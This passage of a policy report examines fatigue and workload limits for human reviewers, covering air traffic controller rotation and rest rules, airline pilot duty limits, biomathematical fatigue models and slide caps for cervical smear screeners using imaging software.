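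The supervisor's case is more directly relevant to rotation, because changing position evidently did not refresh him enough. He had been working for over four hours at several positions, the last two hours or more as supervisor. The board found that his long time at position and his complacency had probably made him less alert, and he did not notice the traffic building up. It also found that he was unlikely to have been short of sleep, so this is a rare case where investigators separated the effect of time at position from that of sleep loss. They inferred his reduced alertness from his hours, what he missed and laboratory work, and did not measure it. The laboratory work included a 1989 simulation in which people took longer to spot two aircraft on the same path and altitude after more than 90 minutes.

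The controllers' contract did not cover him. The board describes controllers' breaks as strictly enforced, but supervisors have no mandatory relief and sometimes work an entire shift without a break. The board recommended that the FAA limit supervisors' time on position.

### Choosing an interval

Shorter stints mean more handovers. The table covers one position staffed for eight hours and assumes, for illustration, that each newcomer needs ten minutes to get fully up to speed.

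| Stint | Takeovers in 8 hours | Share of the shift within ten minutes of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 24 | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 33% |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 17% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 8% |

Handovers hardly matter at a baggage X-ray, where a newcomer probably needs seconds to take over rather than ten minutes. At a busy radar sector, 20-minute stints would leave a newcomer in charge half the time, and the corrected FAA figures give no reason to accept that. They weakly suggest that staying too long becomes dangerous towards two hours. The benefit of a break may fade sooner, though. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* cites two studies by Tucker and colleagues in which attention improved only for the first half-hour or so back at work. A newcomer is still piecing together the traffic during that period, so some of the benefit may go into recovering from the handover.

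The timing of a handover may matter as much as the interval between handovers. One explanation for early errors is that controllers take over during busy periods, which a rule forcing a change at exactly 60 minutes would sometimes cause. A maximum that allows earlier handovers lets the outgoing reviewer choose a lull. Splitting a combined position also requires a briefing, often just when traffic is building, so a supervisor has reason to split it early. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026) explains that the Washington tower kept separate radio frequencies for helicopters and airplanes, which made splitting easier. As a result, helicopter and airplane pilots could not hear each other's transmissions.

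In target approval, how often reviewers rotate would probably depend on the number of unfinished cases. A reviewer working through complete nominations from software could rotate between cases almost as easily as a baggage screener. A reviewer who has spent an hour on a single building and is waiting for a drone to confirm who is inside has a great deal to hand over, and would do better to finish the case first unless the wait is long.

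## Limits on shift length and rest between shifts: pilots and controllers

Limits on duty periods and requirements for rest before them address lost sleep, which breaks and rotation cannot make up for. American airline pilots work under some of the most detailed rules of this kind. The agency that wrote those rules also employs American air traffic controllers, but the controllers' rest rules are simpler and much easier to change.

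### How Part 117 limits a pilot's day

Littler's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Rest Rules*, a law firm's summary, traces the pilots' rules to the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 in Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, after which Congress ordered the FAA to regulate pilot fatigue. An attempt about 15 years earlier had failed, largely because airlines objected to the cost, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) created Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations, which took effect in January 2014 and covers passenger flights. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), cargo airlines may opt in but otherwise keep older limits. Physiology cannot explain this exemption, because cargo pilots need as much sleep as passenger pilots.

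The main limit is on the flight duty period, which starts when the pilot has to report and ends when the aircraft parks after the last flight. Paperwork after parking counts as duty but not as part of this period. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2022), the airline must fix the rest period in advance and leave the pilot free of any responsibility for work, so a night on call does not count as rest.

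The maximum duty period depends on when it starts and how many flights it includes. eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, the version in force in June 2026, allows 14 hours for a pilot who starts between 07:00 and 11:59 and makes one or two flights. With seven or more flights, the limit drops to 11.5 hours. A pilot who starts between midnight and 03:59 gets nine hours, even for a single flight. These limits apply to the basic crew. If the airline adds a third or fourth pilot and somewhere to sleep on board, the limit can rise to 19 hours.

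If two pilots each have two flights, one who reports at 04:30 may work 10 hours, until 14:30, and one who reports at 09:00 may work 14 hours, until 23:00. The *FTDT Calculator* from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a union, lists a separate limit on time in the air by report time, which is eight hours for the first pilot and nine for the second.

Both pilots must have had at least ten hours off, including a chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. To report at 04:30, the first pilot must have finished work by 18:30 the evening before. If he or she goes to bed at 19:30, the body clock's alerting signal is near its peak. The pilot then starts work inside the "window of circadian low", which Part 117 places between 02:00 and 05:59. The second pilot can sleep from midnight to eight. Both have the same rest requirement, but the first pilot's shorter duty makes up for some of the sleep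 he or she probably did not get.

The European Union's scheme, in Regulation 965/2012, follows the same principle but varies less with the time of day.

| Start and number of flights | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 04:30, two flights | 10 hours | 11 hours |
| 04:30, six flights | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 09:00, two flights | 14 hours | 13 hours |
| 09:00, six flights | 12 hours | 11 hours |
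| 23:00, two flights | 10 hours | 11 hours |

With two flights, the early start shortens permitted duty by four hours for an American pilot and two for a European pilot. But European pilots get more rest. They must rest for at least 12 hours at home base, or as long as the previous duty if that was longer, and at least ten hours away from base. The captain can extend the duty by up to two hours on the day.

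### Weekly totals and bad days

A pilot could obey the daily limit every day and still become exhausted, so Part 117 also caps totals. eCFR's *Cumulative limitations* allows 60 hours of flight duty in any 168 consecutive hours (a week) and 190 in any 672 (four weeks). Flight time may not exceed 100 hours in four weeks or 1,000 in a year. These periods are rolling, so an airline cannot schedule a heavy end to one week followed by a heavy start to the next. A pilot who worked four 14-hour days would have four hours left for the rest of that week, and one who worked three 60-hour weeks would have ten hours left for the fourth. Pilots must also have 30 consecutive hours free in every 168. Under the section of Part 117 that ALPA reproduces, a pilot who sees that a rest period will not allow eight hours' sleep must tell the airline and may not report for duty until a rest period does.

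If weather, a breakdown or another unforeseen event disrupts these plans before take-off, the airline and the captain may extend the duty by up to two hours. An FAA legal interpretation confirms that both must agree. The pilot who started at 09:00 could then finish at 01:00. After an extension of more than 30 minutes, the pilot must have the 30-hour break before another is allowed. Once the aircraft is in the air, the captain may exceed the limit by as much as needed to land safely.

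Airlines must report extensions of more than 30 minutes to the FAA within ten days and, if the cause was within their control, take corrective action within 30 days of the extension. FAA's *Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation Extensions* (2026), a notice to inspectors, treats an airline's failure to check the forecast as within its control, even if the airline could truthfully call the storm unforeseen. This stops airlines from using the exception for poor planning, provided inspectors read the reports closely. eCFR's *Emergency and government sponsored operations* describes a looser exception for government-contract flights when crews might have no relief or no safe place to rest.

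### Accidents by hours on duty and time of day

J. H. Goode's *Are Pilots at Risk of Accidents Due to Fatigue?* (2003) examines whether accidents are related to time on duty. Goode studied 55 US airline accidents from 1978 to 1999 in which human factors played a part, and compared the captains' hours on duty at the time with the distribution of duty hours among captains in general.

| Hours on duty | Share of all duty hours | Accidents | Accident share divided by duty share |
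|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 35% | 15 | 0.79 |
| 4–6 | 33% | 15 | 0.84 |
| 7–9 | 23% | 14 | 1.11 |
| 10–12 | 9% | 8 | 1.65 |
| 13 or more | 1% | 3 | 5.62 |

The ratio rises steadily, which fits the argument for a limit. But the last figure depends on three accidents and would be below four with only two. Bad weather may also inflate it, since storms make duties longer and flying more dangerous. Part 117 still allows a pilot who starts at 09:00 to work a duty long enough to fall in that last row.

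In *Relationship between Brazilian Airline Pilot Errors and Time of Day*, de Mello and colleagues (2008) used automatic flight data from an airline with nearly a thousand pilots, counting only the most serious deviations from the company's limits and procedures. The rate in the early morning was 46 per cent higher than in the morning, while the afternoon and night rates were 4 and 5 per cent higher. Darkness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the higher early-morning rate, though only 7 per cent of the flights took place then.

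Neither study isolates the effect of start time, since a pilot flying at 05:00 may have begun at 04:00 or the previous evening. The studies support shorter duties at night and some upper limit by day, but not the exact figures in either scheme.

### The rattler

For decades, many American controllers worked a weekly schedule that broke most of these principles. It was known as the 2-2-1, and controllers nicknamed it "the rattler". In a typical version that the National Academies describe, the controller started at 13:30 on the first two days and at 07:00 on the next two, then returned at 23:00 on the fourth day for a midnight shift that ended at 07:00 on the fifth. Each change moved the start earlier, although the body clock tends to drift later. Only eight hours separated the last day shift from the midnight shift, and some controllers reported sleeping as little as three hours in between.

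Many controllers liked the schedule anyway. It fits five shifts into less than five days and leaves 80 hours or more off before the next week. It also spreads night work across the staff, so nobody has to work nights permanently. Surveys from the late 1990s and 2012 found such schedules in use roughly 60 per cent of the time.

Evidence against the schedule had accumulated for years. When an earlier National Academies committee criticized it in 2014, the controllers' union replied that NASA research had found less fatigue risk over the whole schedule "with proper rest periods", PBS reported. The government had not yet published that research. Insurance Journal's *Study on Air Traffic Controllers’ Chronic Fatigue Kept Secret* (2015) later described a 270-page study, apparently the same one, which found that 76 per cent of controllers in its field sample worked schedules that led to chronic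 fatigue. Even eight to ten hours of recovery sleep might not restore them fully. The union's defence depended on proper rest, which the eight-hour gap before the midnight shift did not provide.

In December 2023, after several near misses, FAA Administrator Michael Whitaker appointed three sleep specialists, Mark Rosekind, Charles Czeisler and Erin Flynn-Evans, to review the evidence. In ten weeks they visited four facilities and analysed 700,000 work hours and days off from more than 10,000 controllers. Their report, which the FAA published in April 2024, listed 58 "opportunities" and urged the agency to act quickly on four: replace the 2-2-1, require sufficient time off before every shift (for example, 10 to 12 hours, and perhaps more before a midnight shift), find out why schedules broke the existing rules, and combine its scattered fatigue policies into one system. Flynn-Evans later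 told Robards, who writes for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, that the panel had identified options and made no formal recommendations, because schedules need input from everyone they affect.

### Twelve hours before a midnight shift, then ten

In *Updated Fatigue Rules*, Whitaker (2024) directed the agency on 19 April to give controllers 10 hours off before any shift and 12 hours off before a midnight shift. A midnight shift is one with most of its hours between 22:30 and 06:30. The previous minimum was nine hours. He gave the agency 90 days to make the change.

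The union objected that he had not consulted it, and the two sides negotiated an agreement, which the FAA (2024) announced on 24 July. It gave controllers 10 hours off between shifts, 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, and limits on consecutive overtime assignments, starting with the following year's schedules. FAA's *Basic Watch Schedule* (2025), in effect from 12 January 2025, applied the 10-hour minimum to shift swaps, overtime and people held over after their shift. Without that clause, a schedule could have met the minimum even when the hours people worked did not.

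The requirement for 12 hours off before a midnight shift lasted less than a year. The FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025), a notice dated 6 August, suspended it for the 2026 schedules. As of October 2026, controllers must have ten hours off before any shift, including a midnight shift, and 12 hours off after a midnight shift. The notice expires on 31 December 2026, so the longer rest before midnight shifts should return on 1 January unless the FAA extends the suspension or rewrites the order.

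The FAA and the union had agreed to the change. The agency said it matched industry rest standards and made busy evenings easier to staff, according to FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*. The comparison with industry is partly fair, since pilots get a ten-hour minimum at any time of day, and a pilot who reports at 23:00 may work ten hours, longer than an ordinary eight-hour midnight shift. But the FAA's own panel had wanted rest to vary with the body clock, and the extra two hours did that.

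They also affected the rattler. With 12 hours' rest, a controller starting at 23:00 must finish the previous shift by 11:00, so an eight-hour shift has to start by 03:00. With ten hours' rest, the earlier shift can run from 05:00 to 13:00. Facilities could therefore schedule a day shift and a midnight shift on the same date again, if the day shift started by 05:00. Meanwhile, a joint group was supposed to recommend ways of eliminating the 2-2-1 in 2026.

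The FAA could reverse itself this quickly because the controllers' rest hours are set in an internal order and a union agreement. Changing the pilots' table would require formal rulemaking. Whitaker had asked his staff to explore regulations like those for pilots, and such regulations would have made the 12 hours of rest harder to remove.

### The union's warning about overtime

When Whitaker issued his directive, the union warned that it could leave gaps in the schedule. Walsh reported in *FAA Announces Revised Air Traffic Controller Rest Guidelines* that if managers filled those gaps with compulsory overtime, controllers would end up more tired, which would defeat the policy's purpose.

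A rest rule reduces the number of people who may fill each shift, but a tower still has the same number of shifts to fill. If a controller who finished at 15:00 can no longer return at 23:00, a facility with nobody to spare will call in a colleague on a day off. The colleague may have had plenty of rest that day but lose the longer break that makes up for a week's lost sleep. A minimum rest between shifts does not prevent this, which is why the July agreement's limits on consecutive overtime matter. India's airlines ran into the same conflict between rest rules and staffing in 2025.

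Controllers averaged 167 hours of overtime each in 2024, up 126 hours since 2013, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing*, and many worked six-day weeks. Most of that increase came before the new rest rules, so managers had little slack when the rules arrived, and the increase is not evidence that the rules caused overtime. Chronic overtime leads to fatigue and burnout, according to the FAA's own workforce plan, as reported in Fox News' *FAA unveils new air traffic controller hiring plan* (2026).

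The FAA disputes how much of the problem comes from a shortage of people. In 2026 it cut its target from 14,633 certified controllers to 12,563, when it had roughly 11,000, and argued that better scheduling could raise the time each controller spends handling traffic from about four hours a shift to more than five. Fewer people could then cover the same positions, but each would have less time per shift for breaks and other work.

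Poor scheduling has played a part. According to the National Academies, the FAA found more than 4,000 breaches of its fatigue rules in the published schedules for 2024. Most facilities use software that does little to stop managers from entering illegal schedules, and the National Academies committee could not tell whether the software or the staff shortage contributed more to the breaches. Under the agreement reported in AVweb's *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (2026), facilities will introduce time tracking, and managers and union representatives will write scheduling guidelines based on expected traffic.

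The union's argument is a sound warning that a regulator should add people or cut work before it lengthens rest. Otherwise, managers must either break the rule or use overtime. The FAA later shortened the rest, citing staffing flexibility, which suggests that this pressure was real.

### How a model scores a roster

A biomathematical fatigue model estimates how alert a schedule will leave people by combining sleep pressure with the body clock. In one widely used model, called SAFTE, which Hursh and colleagues (2004) describe in *Fatigue Models for Applied Research in Warfighting*, sleep is a reservoir that holds 2,880 units. Each minute awake drains half a unit. Sleep refills the reservoir, faster when it is low and more slowly when the body clock opposes sleep. The score at any moment is:

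E = 100 × R / 2,880 + C + I

R is the level of the reservoir. C is the body clock's contribution, which is positive in the early evening and negative before dawn. I is a temporary penalty for grogginess just after waking. A fully rested person scores around 100.

Suppose three controllers each woke with a full reservoir. The first is working at 10:00, two hours after waking. He has used 60 units and the body clock is almost neutral, so his score is about 97. The second is working at 04:00 after sleeping until 22:00. His reservoir is still 94 per cent full, but the body clock lowers his score by nearly ten points, to about 84. The third is also working at 04:00 but has been awake since 08:00 the previous day. His reservoir is down to 79 per cent, and his score is about 69.

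The second controller's score is optimistic, since few people can sleep well enough through the afternoon and evening to fill the reservoir. It is still 13 points below the first controller's. More rest before a midnight shift can narrow the gap but not close it.

The software scores a whole roster by repeating the calculation through every shift, usually estimating sleep from the gaps between shifts. A planner can then compare schedules by their lowest score or by how much working time scores below a chosen threshold.

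Hursh and colleagues (2006), in *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules*, tested the model on American train crews. They used the crews' work histories for the 30 days before each of 400 accidents with human causes and 1,000 with other causes. Human-caused accidents became more likely as the score fell, and at scores of 50 or below they were 65 per cent more common than expected by chance. The other accidents showed no such relationship, which makes it less likely that low scores merely reflected dangerous conditions at night.

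A fatigue score still describes an average person who slept when the model assumed. The National Academies note that people differ considerably in how fatigue affects them and that fatigue is hard to measure. SAFTE's basic equation also has no term for caseload, so the score is the same for a quiet night as for a busy one.

### Fixed limits or a fatigue risk management system

Part 117 lets an airline exceed any of its fixed limits if the FAA approves a fatigue risk management system that provides at least an equivalent level of safety. The system must include a fatigue policy, training, ways for staff to report fatigue and incidents, monitoring of crews, and an evaluation of its own performance.

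An airline that wanted to schedule a duty half an hour over the limit might first use a model to estimate the fatigue it would cause. It could then ask volunteers on trial flights to wear sleep monitors and take reaction-time tests, and compare their results with those of crews on a duty within the limit. After approval it would have to keep monitoring, since crews may sleep less once the trial is over.

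Supporters of risk management systems argue that fixed limits are crude. Part 117's table sets the same limit for a pilot who slept nine hours as for one who slept four, and allows a duty of 13 hours 50 minutes but not one of 14 hours 10. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reports that a panel of aerospace medicine specialists rejected the way the FAA and other regulators set limits, and wanted them based on research on sleep and the body clock. Part 117 has since moved some way towards that. FAA guidance presents a risk management system as a complement to the limits that gives operators more flexibility.

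The main argument for fixed limits is that anyone can check them. A pilot or an inspector needs only a clock and a roster, whereas a claim of equivalent safety depends on data that the operator collects and has a financial interest in. The FAA's experience with its own controllers is discouraging. It has had a fatigue risk management system for them since 2011, alongside its fixed rules. The 2024 panel found the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff running about 30 activities, and little sign that anyone had checked whether the activities worked. The National Academies committee questioned how an effective system could have let the 2-2-1 schedule continue. It also noted that few studies have evaluated such systems as a whole, although some of their components are associated with better safety figures.

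Fixed limits work best as the default, with exceptions only for operators that can prove their own schedules are safe. Accidents are too rare to provide that proof, so airlines rely on sleep records and reaction times, which are indirect measures. A target approval cell could collect the same data, but if it kept no record of its own errors, it could not show that alert staff were approving fewer bad targets, so it would have to start with fixed limits.

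## Caps on the number of cases: cervical smears, prescriptions and scans

A case cap controls how many cases a reviewer has to judge in the time allowed, which limits on hours and rest do not. American law sets such a cap for the laboratory staff who examine cervical smears.

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix. A screener, whose job title is cytotechnologist, searches the cells on a glass slide under a microscope for signs of cancer or of changes that could lead to it. Slides that look abnormal go to a pathologist. A slide that the screener calls negative usually gets no second look, and most slides are negative. In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025), 93.5 per cent of 1,500 consecutive cases in a large American laboratory were negative. As in baggage screening, one person looks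 for something rare, and if that person misses it, the case is cleared.

### How the limit came to be 100

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* described "Pap mills", cut-price laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalled that before 1988 some screeners were paid piece rates and others had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) followed in 1988, and a cap on the number of slides became a central part of the regulations under them.

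A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, across all the laboratories where they work, and must take at least eight hours to do so. The limit is proportionately lower for anyone who screens for less time, so someone screening for four hours may examine at most 50 slides. *Informatics applied to cytology* expresses the same limit as 12.5 slides an hour. The supervising pathologist must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Under the regulation, 100 slides is an absolute maximum that "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".

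Little evidence supports the limit of 100. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official to a federal advisory committee, attributes it to expert consensus. Moriarty told Paxton that the original numbers had no scientific backing. Some laboratory directors think 100 is too many for anybody, while others believe that some screeners work better above it because they get into a rhythm.

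Personal limits were supposed to correct for this, since a slower or less accurate screener should have a lower one. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, estimated in Paxton's article that 95 to 99 per cent of screeners had a limit of the full 100 slides. He had also never met a laboratory that caught its own breaches. Supervisors checked that nobody had passed 100 in a day but did not divide the slides by the hours, so a screener who did 70 in four hours would go unnoticed. When inspectors find a breach, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide that person examined that day. As recently as 2024, inspectors cited a laboratory with only two screeners for not reassessing either one's limit when due and for having no working procedure to reduce the limit on short days.

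### Software that chooses where to look

Since 2003, software has done part of the search for abnormal cells. The ThinPrep Imaging System, made by Hologic, scans each slide and picks the 22 fields of view that seem most likely to contain them. A rival system, FocalPoint GS, reached the market in 2008 and picks ten. The screener first looks only at those fields and classes the slide as negative if they all look normal. Otherwise, the screener examines the whole slide, which laboratories call a full manual review.

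The FDA approved the first system for up to 200 slides a day and the second for up to 170. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) explains how these limits were compatible with the legal cap of 100. The CLIA regulations require laboratories that use such devices to follow the manufacturer's instructions. Those instructions contained the higher limits, so the limits took effect without any change to the regulations.

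The makers based both numbers on their own clinical trials, extrapolating the screeners' hourly pace to an eight-hour day. Elsheikh, who chaired the task force on automated screening, found that most of the screeners had worked short days. In the ThinPrep trial, six of the eight averaged between 4.2 and 6.1 hours of screening a day. The fastest screener's pace came to 230 slides for a full day, but this person had averaged only 4.2 hours. In the FocalPoint trial, nobody averaged more than five hours.

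The gap between the laboratories shrinks if the trial scaled its figures to eight hours, as the FocalPoint trial did. At the fastest ThinPrep laboratory, screeners averaged 4.5 hours a day at a pace equivalent to 204 slides, so they would have examined about 115 slides a day. At the slowest, they averaged 7.8 hours at a pace equivalent to 109, and would have examined about 106. The laboratory whose pace seemed to justify 200 slides a day therefore screened only about nine more than the one whose pace seemed to justify 109. The screeners at the fastest laboratory may have been quicker. Or about 110 slides may have been close to what a person could do in a day, and those who finished in little more than half the time then stopped.

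The trial could not show whether screeners slowed down or became careless in their later hours because, according to Gutierrez, the researchers recorded each person's hours and slides per day but not the time spent on each slide. Extrapolation assumes that screeners perform the same in the eighth hour as in the second. The vigilance decrement, lost sleep and eye strain are reasons to doubt that.

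### What 200 slides a day leaves for looking

Reviewing 200 slides in an eight-hour day allows 144 seconds for each. Elsheikh estimated that placing and aligning a slide took 48 seconds, and that checking the patient's details and entering the result on the computer took another 43. The trials had left out most of the computer work. On these estimates, 53 seconds remain for looking at 22 fields.

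The calculation applies to any job with a fixed amount of handling per case:

t = (H − B) / N − k

Here t is the time left for judging each case, H the length of the working day, B the time spent on breaks, N the number of cases and k the handling time per case. Using Elsheikh's figure of 91 seconds for k gives these results for the ThinPrep system:

| Slides a day | Total seconds per slide | Left for the 22 fields | Per field | Left if breaks take an hour |
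|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | 197 | 9.0 | 161 |
| 150 | 192 | 101 | 4.6 | 77 |
| 200 | 144 | 53 | 2.4 | 35 |

Doubling the number of slides halves the total time per slide but cuts the time for looking by almost three quarters, because handling each slide takes as long as before. The last column excludes the hour of breaks and lunch that the task force recommends. At 200 slides, that leaves about a second and a half per field and no spare time for a slide that needs a full manual review. Software that shortens the handling can therefore help the reviewer more than software that shortens the looking, provided the employer does not raise N to match.

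### Screeners who sped up

Two small studies tested what happens when people work closer to the limit. In the first, published in 2010, Elsheikh and colleagues asked three screeners using the ThinPrep system to increase their output over eight weeks. The screeners began at their usual pace, then worked as fast as they thought they could without harming quality, and finally worked 15 per cent faster than that. The researchers told them that there was no quota and that quality came first.

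Average output rose from 87 slides a day to 118, still far below 200. The share of slides the screeners called abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, a later article on medical image decisions, reports that time per slide in the study dropped from 5 minutes to 3.7 and false negatives rose from 3.8 to 7.0 per cent.

Abnormal calls could have fallen because the patients in the later weeks were healthier or because the screeners raised fewer false alarms. The researchers checked this using the many slides classed as atypical squamous cells (ASC), which look odd but not clearly diseased. Laboratories often test these patients for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. As the screeners sped up, ASC calls fell from 6.7 to 4.9 per cent of slides, while the share of ASC cases that tested positive for HPV rose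 from 47.6 to 58.6 per cent. This suggests that the screeners had raised their threshold for calling a slide abnormal.

The two pairs of figures also allow a rough estimate of which abnormal calls were lost at the higher threshold. If the laboratory tested all the ASC cases for HPV, HPV-negative cases fell from about 3.5 to 2.0 per 100 slides, and HPV-positive ones from 3.2 to 2.9. Most of the lost calls would therefore have tested negative for the virus. That makes the drop in abnormal calls less alarming than it looks, but it does not account for the false negatives. Elsheikh also reports that detection of high-grade lesions, the changes most likely to become cancer, fell.

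The second study, by Levi and colleagues, repeated the design over six weeks with three other screeners, a different laboratory and the FocalPoint system. Output rose from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day. Time spent on the ten fields fell from 5.5 to 3.7 minutes a slide, and abnormal calls fell from 15.5 to 10.5 per cent. The screeners asked for a full manual review on 19 per cent of slides, down from 38 per cent at the start. False negatives increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain because Elsheikh's presentation gives it both as a rise from 1 to 6.9 per cent and as a rise of 60 per cent, which cannot both be right.

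Six people is a small sample, and neither study had a control group working at a steady pace over the same weeks. Elsheikh concedes that other screeners might have performed differently, and that these ones might have adapted with more time or with feedback on their mistakes. He answers that the laboratories had picked good performers, and that two laboratories with different machines got the same result. He says larger studies are scarce because few laboratories can spare three or four screeners for several months.

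Other research found problems at a similar workload. A 2010 comparison by Renshaw, which Elsheikh summarizes, found that workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day. Between 60 and 103, screeners using the imaging system caught more high-grade lesions than those working by hand. Above 103, about half the number the FDA had approved, the losses from working faster cancelled out that advantage.

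Ordinary quality control would struggle to detect any of this in one person. American laboratories re-examine 10 per cent of the slides that screeners call negative. Suppose a screener reads 100 slides a day for 125 days, and 5.8 per cent are truly abnormal, the share in Murphy and colleagues' sample. Rescreening would find about three missed abnormal slides in six months if the screener missed 3.8 per cent of them, and about five if the screener missed 7 per cent. A supervisor who had to reassess the screener's limit twice a year could not distinguish that difference from chance.

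### Half a slide, one slide, a slide and a half

Neither leaflet explained how to count a slide that a screener had looked at twice, first through the chosen fields and then in full. Government inspectors and inspectors from the College of American Pathologists counted these slides differently. In July 2010 the FDA settled the matter with a notice, *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. A slide on which the screener sees only the fields counts as half a slide, one that goes straight to full manual review counts as one, and one that gets both counts as one and a half. The total may not exceed 100 in a day of at least eight hours. The notice also warned laboratories against using the limit as a target.

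With the weights, the real maximum depends on how often the screener takes a closer look. If every slide starts with the fields and a share p then gets a full review, each one costs 0.5 + p on average, so the most a person may screen is:

N = 100 / (0.5 + p)

N is 200 when p is zero, 143 when p is 20 per cent, and 114 when p is 38 per cent, the rate at which Levi's screeners began. A screener can therefore reach the 200 in the original approval only if no slide needs a second look.

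This is a better rule than a flat count, because it gives some credit for thorough work, but it still misses much of what goes wrong under pressure. With Levi's averages, the formula gives a workload of 67 at the start and 79 at the end, which is still well under the limit of 100. The screeners were reading 49 per cent more slides, but their official workload rose by only 17 per cent because they were also giving fewer slides a closer look.

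The weights may also affect behaviour. A screener who pauses over a doubtful cell and asks for a full review uses three times as much of the day's allowance as one who lets it go. Bredt told Paxton that some people in the field thought this penalized screeners for finding abnormalities, and that a slide with both reviews should count as one slide. Their argument has some merit, since a screener who has already studied the fields knows what to look for. But counting it as one slide would remove the time the rule sets aside for the second look. The penalty matters only if managers are pressing screeners to review more slides, and then it would be better to change the pressure than the weights.

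The weights imply an assumed time for each type of review, which Gutierrez calculates as 2.4 minutes for the fields alone, 4.8 for a full review and 7.2 for both. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention timed 102 screeners, the median time for a full review was close to the 4.8 minutes that a cap of 100 implies. A cap based on the slowest quarter of reviews would have had to be lower.

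He also suggested personal weights. The imaging system would measure how long each screener took over each kind of slide, update the weights every few weeks and count the day's work automatically. This would end the arithmetic errors that Bredt kept finding. But a screener who started to rush would soon have lower weights and be allowed more slides, so the system would encourage rushing. Gutierrez suggested confining the weights to a middle range, such as the 25th to the 75th percentile of the measured times, which would limit the damage but not remove the incentive. When the FDA cleared a new system in 2024, it kept the fixed weights.

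### A gallery in place of a slide

That system, Hologic's Genius, photographs the whole slide and uses a neural network to pick cells for an on-screen gallery, in five rows of six images with six more per row in reserve. The screener has to go through the entire gallery because the software does not rank the images by importance. The screener handles far less glass, which should make k in the formula much smaller. Under Hologic's instructions for users, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), each case counts as half a slide, so the limit is again 200 cases a day.

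FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* reports on 12 screeners at four laboratories, each of whom judged nearly 500 cases. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and speed was almost unrelated to the share of abnormal slides a screener caught. The fastest screener caught 92.3 per cent of abnormal slides and correctly cleared 93.8 per cent of normal ones, while the slowest caught 98.0 per cent but cleared only 72.6 per cent. The fastest scored slightly higher on d′, a measure of sensitivity that combines the two rates (2.96 against 2.65), though the two screeners read different slides.

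The FDA's figures are compatible with the findings of Elsheikh and Levi. The FDA compared different people, each working at their own pace, and some may be fast because they are good. Elsheikh and Levi made the same people work faster. A fast expert can be as accurate as a slow one even if both get worse when hurried.

The test was also easier than the job in one respect, because between 31 and 39 per cent of the cases were abnormal, several times the share in routine work. Buser's baggage screeners were more willing to call a bag dangerous when dangerous bags were common. The study's screeners did not work on it full time, so the timings do not show how accurate anyone would be in the last hour of a day of 200 cases. The 2003 trial did not show this either.

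Results since then are mixed but mostly encouraging. In Murphy and colleagues' comparison, the average time a screener spent on a case fell from 133 seconds with the older ThinPrep system to 65 with Genius. Reviewers agreed with the original diagnosis on 74 of 87 abnormal cases with Genius and 66 with the older system, a difference that could be due to chance. On negative cases, agreement fell from 96.1 per cent with the older system to 92.0 with Genius, so Genius produced more false alarms or disputed calls.

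*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed the same laboratory group through the change, using records of more than half a million cases. Screeners went from 74.5 cases a day each to 94.7, and one went from 61 to 122.5. Abnormal diagnoses rose from 4.9 to 6.4 per cent of cases, whereas in Elsheikh's study they fell as people sped up. This suggests that the software let screeners work faster before their accuracy suffered. It is not proof, because the share of abnormal diagnoses does not measure how many abnormal slides the screeners missed, and the mix of patients may have changed. Hologic employed one of this study's five researchers and two of the eight on the earlier one.

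The laboratory still received about 750 cases a day, but the number of screeners on a typical day fell from 10.4 to 8.1. The laboratory used the time the software saved to do the same work with fewer people. This is a reasonable choice in a field that is short of staff, but it means that little of the saved time went into longer looks at difficult cases.

### Seventy, eighty or a hundred a day

In 2011 the task force recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, which equals 100 actual slides if a fifth of them get a full review. According to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, the limit applies to the laboratory's average so that a quick screener can exceed it and a slow one can stay below. The task force also wanted at least 15 per cent of slides to get a full manual review, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that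 was higher. This second rule deals with the fault in the counting formula, since a laboratory could not meet it by doing fewer full reviews.

Several professional societies endorsed the recommendations, and at a 2012 meeting Birdsong (2012) presented a joint call to reassess the limits, focusing on how workload affects sensitivity. The FDA still kept its ceiling at 100. Lowering it might have changed less than the argument suggests. In a survey of 31 laboratories that Elsheikh cites, every hospital laboratory averaged 100 slides or fewer a day per screener, and 88 per cent of the others averaged 120 or fewer, counting each slide as one. None averaged close to 200. However, the survey covered only about 5 per cent of the workforce, and most of the big commercial laboratories, where the pressure is likely to be greatest, did not take part.

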